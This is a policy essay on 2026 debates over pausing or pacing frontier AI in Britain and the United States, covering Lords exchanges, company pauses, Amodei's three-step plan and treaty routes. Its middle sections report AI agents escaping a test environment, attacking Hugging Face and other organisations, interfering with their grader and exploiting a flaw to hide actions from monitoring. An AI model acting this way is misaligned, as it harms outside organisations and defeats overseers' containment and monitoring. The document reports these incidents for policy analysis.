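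Clement-Jones thought regulating use would fail for a more basic reason: nobody can regulate the use of a system cleverer than the regulator. He had made a similar point on 8 January, when he asked Lord Leong, who was answering for the government, whether the policy gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that ministers were still working out which to regulate. He doubted that a single bill could cover everything and said that safety was "not about stopping progress".

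Lord Fairfax of Cameron, the Conservative who opened the debate on 8 January, had asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Leong accepted none of these requests. He said some experts thought AI with human-level general ability might arrive by 2030, and promised to prepare for rapid progress.

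In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a transcript of questions on 26 January, Clement-Jones complained that 18 months had passed without even a consultation. Lloyd would not speculate about future legislation. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, said that rules on superintelligence would have to be global because research could move anywhere, and asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to convene other countries. Lloyd answered by listing trade deals and partnerships that include discussions on AI.

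The exchanges of 3 February were similar. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, compared AI to medical research and weapons manufacturing and asked when independent testing would become a legal requirement. Leong said the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully, to keep the country competitive. The government's reluctance thus went well beyond a moratorium, since it had not yet proposed the domestic law it had promised, which needed no American consent.

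### Liz Kendall's "double betrayal" and PauseAI's reply

Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, made the clearest ministerial attack on a pause on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. She noted calls to "Pause AI", including in Parliament, and said a pause would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. In the published text, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that a country that retreated from progress would leave the technology "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage".

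She did not name the people she was answering. Besides the peers, she may have meant Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament. In the transcript on Westminster Brief, the opening speaker thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI for their help in preparing.

PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that Kendall had attacked a proposal nobody serious was making. The group wants an international agreement to pause frontier systems but exempt narrow tools, such as those for medical diagnosis. It does not want Britain to pause alone. Joseph Miller, its British director, said the country that hosted the Bletchley summit should "lead it, not duck it".

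Miller was right that Kendall's objection does not apply to a halt that also binds other countries. But his side is less united than he suggested. Fairfax wanted Britain to prevent superintelligence at home as well as seek a treaty, and ControlAI's draft bill would restrict precursors to superintelligence under British law while the government negotiated. Both would limit Britain before any other country had agreed to the same limits, though neither would shut down the British AI industry. Kendall could fairly have asked what Britain would lose under these limits and whether they would make a treaty more likely.

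Other parts of her speech fit the campaigners' case. She said that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, and that control of AI was becoming more concentrated. She also wanted closer work with other middle powers such as Canada, Japan and Germany, which Britain would need if it wanted to draft a treaty before Washington was ready. But she meant work on joint investment, standards for the use of AI and methods for testing models, and she stressed that none of it should weaken the relationship with the United States.

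The government's position had hardly moved by the summer. On 20 May Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that responsible development depended on AISI, a wider industry of AI auditors and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords on 23 June that Britain was working through summits, the G7, the UN and the network of institutes. In July Andy Burnham's new government faced questions about its decision to disband Kendall's department, as Saran reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026).

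### Whether American refusal rules out a moratorium

An effective moratorium is impossible for as long as the United States refuses to take part, and other countries have no realistic way round that refusal. The governments that control Goldsmith's choke points could in theory stop supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking machines, but this would ruin some of their own largest companies, and several of them rely on American military protection. American developers would also keep the chips they already have. China would have little reason to stop while its main rival carried on.

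A ban in Britain alone would be legal and feasible, but Google could move the affected research to California. The ban's value would be as an example to other countries, like the 14-day limit on embryo research that the Warnock committee recommended, and the present US administration seems unlikely to follow it.

Hunt's immediate request was for Britain to start discussing a moratorium with its partners, and governments can discuss a treaty that one of them opposes. Neville-Jones thought such talks were unlikely to get started. Both could be right if middle powers began by discussing definitions and inspection and left the decision on a halt until later. Washington might treat even this as hostile and withdraw co-operation that Britain values, including the access that American companies give AISI. Neither Hunt nor Neville-Jones discussed that risk, though it may matter more to ministers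 than any argument about superintelligence.

Neville-Jones's argument supports the view that a moratorium probably won't happen before 2029, but it gives no reason to expect one that year. Trump's departure in January 2029 would remove the obstacle she named, but his successor might keep the policy, and China would still have to agree. Trump could also change his mind before he leaves office, as Reagan's example suggests.

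The risk of waiting for another US president depends on when superintelligence might arrive. Fairfax feared in January 2026 that governments had only about five years to act, and Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, thought it might be less. On Fairfax's estimate, a new president would have about two years left. Negotiators spent over a decade on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which then took more than four years to come into force after it opened for signature in 1993. On that timeline, governments that began work only in 2029 would almost certainly be too late, which is a good reason to draft the text and develop the inspections now. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the Lords on 3 February that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. If he is right, waiting for another president would carry very little risk.

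## June to September 2026: AI companies pause some work and ask for a slower pace

No leading developer stopped training after the 2023 letter. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work for days or weeks, and several of the industry's best-known leaders said they wanted a slower pace. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to restart, and neither paused as part of an agreement with a rival.

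### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had promised to support a pause only if others joined in. Anthropic dropped a stronger promise on 24 February. Its safety rules had required it to halt development if safety fell behind capability, according to Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic might therefore never have to pause, depending on what counts as a significant lead.

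In *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design their successors with little human input. Scientific American reported that the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described the post as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause. That is a stronger claim than Scientific American's, in which Anthropic wanted the option to exist but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

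Anthropic conceded that a pause would probably need something like the Cold War arms treaties, and that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It promised that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would study what a credible slowdown requires. The Internet Governance Project (2026) replied that detecting violations would not be enough, because the governments that complied could not force a large country to stop. MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness. The project also thought a working pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing, but a pause could rely mostly on inspecting large data centres in its first years.

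### Agents attack outside systems

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to interfere with the system grading them. These figures come from *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

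OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and named a second victim, Modal Labs. Axios reported that Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

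Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations. The incidents showed that two leading developers could not reliably contain the models they already had, although they did not involve superintelligence or AI systems building better ones. Unreliable containment is a problem for any plan, such as Bostrom's, in which developers build a much stronger system and study it in isolation before release.

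### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

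The request covers only the automation of AI research, so training runs that people plan and direct might fall outside it. The government could meet the request in full by funding research on verification and sending experts to international talks, without any company having to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the tools as a way to slow development if that ever became necessary. The letter does not specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary.

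John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that laboratories should start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* went further by proposing domestic regulation. It defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, whether or not AI did the research.

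Some opponents of the letter want AI to advance fast, and some worry about giving any group the power to steer it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz accepts that pacing would create such a power and that there are reasons to fear it. He thinks people should work out the best way to use it, because they may need it to keep control of AI. He also points out that the pace the opponents call fast is slow compared with what automated research might bring.

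### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic paused different stages of training. In pretraining, the first large stage, a model learns by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's.

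| Company | When | Work that stopped | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Outside cyber-security tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | To improve security and alignment |
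| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To meet a higher standard before training, with no incident behind it |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traced the September incident to a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and that they reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and triggers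 an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

Anthropic's November delay is the longest of the pauses with a stated length and the only one that a company described as purely precautionary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better protection for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

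These pauses show that a developer can stop its most advanced work quickly, absorb the cost and start again.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors and that the July attack had hardened his view. Within six to 12 months, he warned, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express set out his plan:

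1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment during training as well as afterwards.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

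Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei also wanted tighter restrictions on sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, which would not make the third step easier to negotiate.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right". Neither had endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would protect the public from misuse of a new model but would do little about a model that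 escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents had. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts Hassabis among the supporters.

Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. Although some of Meta's employees had signed the July letter, he said it was up to each company to make its technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Two weeks later, Meta did sign the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. An agreement without Meta would leave a serious gap because the company has so much compute.

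The first step, giving evaluators access, has proved harder than the promise suggested. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. In October two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

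### Why companies say they cannot halt together

A company that pauses alone can choose what work to stop, keep the details secret and restart when it is satisfied. In a verified halt, all competitors would stop the same work, outsiders would check that they had, and nobody could restart until the agreed conditions were met. None of the 2026 pauses had these features. Executives give three main reasons why companies cannot arrange such a halt by themselves.

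The first is competition. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but only if each company could see that the others were following them. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that assurance.

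Investors also expect growth. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, after the company had said in its filing that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reported. A long halt would interrupt that process. Holland & Knight list directors' duties to their company and its shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. Yet Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so a listed company can evidently slow down for a short time, though nobody has tested whether shareholders would accept a year-long delay.

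Antitrust law is the third obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Another law softens these rules for joint research, but the law firm Holland & Knight thinks it would only partly protect the companies, and that they may need an exemption from Congress. Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support.

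Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement but not to a moratorium imposed by law, because if Congress ordered every developer to stop, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Legislation would also bind Meta and ease competitive pressure within the United States. It would not bind Chinese developers, so companies that want a slower pace at home still ask for international co-ordination.

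### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their own position. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that costly regulation would crush new companies, and that openly released models are the main long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also questions the evaluators' independence. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article traces part of its funding to a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

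Fudan University pointed out that the June post came a few days after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the call may be an attempt to head off stricter government regulation. It makes the same complaint about Hassabis, who stepped down as head of Google DeepMind later in the year to work on AI governance. He and his team want a public-private body to set safety standards, and the article warns that companies could have too much influence over it.

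Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that he wants binding law as well as voluntary standards. He considers regulation the most effective way to control the pace of frontier development, because it reaches companies that refuse to co-operate. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with safety rules. These positions would be strange if he only wanted to avoid regulation. Rules aimed at frontier companies would also exempt most start-ups, at least until they reached the frontier.

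Anthropic's lobbying supports the critics' case better than the timing of its essays does. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of what Amodei proposed in November. But he said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his conclusion that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He suggested testing the company by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

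A company can profit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed. Its motives matter more for the details of how a slowdown would work, such as who chooses and pays the evaluators and whether a regulator can stop a training run when the company objects.

### Where the companies stood in early December

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Crossing the first would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers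 to say the same.

OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers can track perplexity during training, so in principle they could stop at an agreed level. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same test text and counts words the same way. A low score also does not show what a model would do with its abilities. OpenAI promised to publish its own progress on the measure. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the proposal builds on Pachocki's 22 November essay.

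Amodei published the second part of his essay on the same day. He asked for laws requiring risk assessments before training, independent testing backed by government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

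That waiting period by itself would still allow four to six generations of models a year. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, objected that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on as before with official approval.

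Meta's position had changed less. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, but his statement did not commit Meta to slowing down with anyone.

Amodei still rejected a pause. A verified halt that included authoritarian states would answer his objection that those states might build AI first, but not his other two objections. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. Hassabis had given a conditional yes to a similar question in January, but he no longer runs Google DeepMind.

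## 2026: what the US government said and did

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments for common safety rules. The Trump administration had rejected a pause and was urging other governments not to create new bodies to oversee AI. But it also discussed AI incidents with China, signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies and debated a new domestic regulator, so US policy leaves more room for negotiation than Trump's speeches suggest.

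### The G20 and the United Nations in September

The United States chaired the G20 in 2026, which gave it control of the agenda. On 1 September, as ministers met in North Carolina, a White House official said that the US would press member countries not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, pointed out that the US wanted to prevent the creation of bodies that could write rules, rather than propose rules it preferred. The G20 cannot compel its members, but governments cite its agreed statements when making domestic policy. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety.

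G20 leaders will not meet until 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami, so as of early December it is still unclear whether the other members will accept the American request. The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to a Romanian news report, *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026).

In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and would watch it through the Department of Justice.

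The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, ruled out a voluntary US slowdown, a possibility these events had left open. He told the UN Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). This is the clearest official rejection of a moratorium in 2026.

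Trump also announced that his government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September required agencies to use the new term where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. American officials now use "super intelligence" for everything from chatbots upwards, which is awkward for campaigners because a treaty banning "superintelligence" could sound to those officials like a ban on all AI.

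### The White House accord

On the day of that order, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

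1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cyber security, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

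The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will write the standards themselves at regular meetings.

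Signatories promised to fix any fault an audit finds, but not to stop training in the meantime. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign. Their companies own a large part of the world's AI compute, so the accord would be a poor basis for a compute cap.

The accord might still lead to legislation. Its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Outside auditors would also learn how the companies' systems work, and a later regulator could hire those auditors.

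### Who runs American AI policy

In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* describes Clayton's task as developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", which is different from limiting development. His appointment could matter if US policy changed, because the agencies he co-ordinates would have to look for hidden foreign data centres during a halt.

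The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its duties include co-ordinating prosecutions, acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's force, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memorandum creating it mainly addresses misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July, so prosecutors who look for a human culprit may struggle to deal with that kind of failure.

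The Commerce Department's testing centre, which dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. Anthropic's contract with Accenture for outside evaluation is worth $200 million a year, 20 times the centre's budget. That budget would pay for few of the domestic inspectors a government needs if it refuses foreign ones.

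Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, also reported tension between the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office over control of AI policy. Commerce controls chip exports and the testing centre, while one source described Kratsios's staff as "thinkers" without regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

Important decisions were still open in September. The White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release but had not published it. Officials were debating a regulator similar to FINRA, the industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision, even though the administration was asking other countries not to create any new bodies. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed any new regulator because he thought enough laws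 already applied to AI.

None of these reported disputes was about whether to halt development. A review before release could become a power to delay that release, but the developer could keep training the model's successor.

### What Washington has refused and what it has accepted

The US has taken different positions on a halt to frontier AI development, a binding treaty, international inspectors and talks about limiting AI.

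| Proposal | US position in early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to frontier development | Refused | Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify a pause |
| A binding global treaty | Refused | Trump rejected any "globalist scheme", and the US did not join more than 20 countries that called for binding safeguards |
| An international inspectorate | Refused | Officials asked G20 members not to create oversight bodies |
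| Talks | Accepted | Kratsios supported sharing best practices, and US officials discussed a warning system for AI incidents with China |

The administration's position on a binding agreement between the US and China alone is less clear. Kratsios's statement rules out a halt in any form, but his and Trump's other objections were to global bodies and global rules. Neither has publicly ruled out a two-country treaty on something less than a halt, such as advance notice of large training runs.

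Trump is willing to sign documents with rivals. On 19 November he, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. According to STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026), it covered nuclear security, energy, UN reform and the powers of international courts, but not AI. The leaders stressed that such courts should depend on the consent of states. The declaration fits Trump's position on AI, since he is hostile to international authorities but interested in direct deals between powerful governments.

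The warning system under discussion resembles the early steps in MIRI's draft treaty. Those steps do not limit training, so an administration's acceptance of one is weak evidence that it will accept the rest of the treaty.

### The race with China

The administration gives three reasons for its policy, and Trump returns most often to competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he posted on 21 September, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. A serious argument for this position is that if advanced AI gives a decisive military and economic advantage, the leading country has the most to lose by stopping. If a rival continued in secret, the leader might find out too late to recover. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, similarly argued that the US must not fall behind, though he wanted it to keep the ability to intervene.

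Senator Bernie Sanders answered that a driver heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes", Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reported. A lead in AI is worth nothing if the winner cannot control what it has built. Sanders' bill with Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and direct the US to pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from building it, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

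A problem with Sanders's bill is that it would pause American development before China had agreed to anything. If the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, diplomats would have very little time to secure a matching Chinese commitment. But Trump told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he is right, the US could stop for longer without losing its lead while it sought a deal, so his claim weakens his own case against a short pause.

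### Growth

Trump also promised not to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. David Meier, an economist at the Swiss bank Julius Baer, considers AI spending and the foreign money it attracts an important support for the dollar, according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026). Much of that spending is a bet on more capable models, so a halt would remove part of the reason for it. Americans would probably notice the lost investment before any benefit from greater safety.

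Casar answers that a ban would leave existing products alone. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," he said in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). That would protect people who already use AI but not investors who have paid for the next generation. Other critics doubt that voters share in the gains. The National reported polls showing frustration with the industry over the environment, its spending and the attention it took from inflation and energy prices. These complaints concern data centres more than superintelligence, but they weaken growth as a reason to refuse regulation.

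Although growth is a strong argument against stopping all frontier training, it is a weak one against preparing for a possible halt, because research on verification would cost very little compared with what AI companies spend.

### Distrust of international bodies

Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the UN to help countries build their own expertise instead of creating a global regulator. A supporter could add that UN inspectors from rival states might steal American secrets, and that American voters could not remove them. The administration's distrust of international institutions extends beyond AI. It did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to the G20 summit, according to *Τραμπ*,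 a Greek news report from myportal.gr.

Trump made a weaker argument, that the people warning about AI had also claimed global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traced this claim to a 2018 UN report on the danger of warming beyond 1.5 degrees Celsius, which made no such prediction. Even if someone had made it, their mistake would be little evidence about whether developers can control AI.

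Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the main American reply at the same Security Council meeting. He said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people would have to co-operate. That leaves open who would enforce an agreement. Kratsios's preference for national expertise would be more convincing if the federal testing centre had a larger budget.

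### Treaties, executive agreements and laws

A president would need separate legal powers to agree to a moratorium with other countries and to impose it on American companies.

Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats in the midterm elections of 3 November, with two races still undecided. Even if every Democrat voted for a treaty, it would need 11 to 13 Republican votes. That is difficult but possible, since 13 Republicans voted for the New START nuclear treaty in 2010. A Republican president might find the votes more easily. The Senate approved Reagan's 1987 missile treaty by 93 votes to 5.

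The president can ask both houses of Congress to approve an executive agreement by ordinary legislation, which does not require two-thirds of the Senate. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with an agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years, probably the closest American precedent for a temporary halt. A president can also make some agreements without Congress, such as a promise to warn Beijing about AI incidents.

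Such a promise would not by itself allow the president to stop a company from training a model. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize private steel mills without authority from Congress, and AI companies would cite that ruling. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States accepts a significant limit on its armaments, and opponents could argue that it covers military AI.

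Congress could impose a domestic halt over the president's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it could not negotiate a treaty for him. The table shows how many Republican votes each route would need if every Democrat supported it, based on 54 to 56 Democratic senators and 252 to 261 Democratic representatives. For the House, the lower figure is Novak's early count, and the higher is an estimate from *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote.

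| Route | Votes needed | Republicans needed | President's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 to 13 senators | Must negotiate and ratify it |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | 60 senators, 218 representatives | 4 to 6 senators | Must negotiate and sign it |
| Executive agreement without Congress | None | None | Can act alone, but would struggle to bind companies |
| Domestic law | 60 senators, 218 representatives | 4 to 6 senators | Must sign it or let it pass |
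| Domestic law over a veto | 67 senators, 290 representatives | 11 to 13 senators, 29 to 38 representatives | Not needed, but the law binds only the US |

A later president could leave most international agreements without asking Congress. In 2002, George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2019, Donald Trump left the missile treaty Ronald Reagan had signed. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Trump withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

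A domestic law is harder to undo, because repealing it takes another act of Congress. China would therefore have the most reason to trust an American commitment that was also backed by a law, though the commitment would still depend on future presidents enforcing that law.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in the midterms, winning at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January 2027 they can investigate companies, bargain over spending and block Trump's nominees. The day after the election, Trump reminded them that he could still veto their bills.

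Of the main proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill would halt frontier development. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courcould dissolve companies that did. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). If it isn't enacted before the next Congress begins, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

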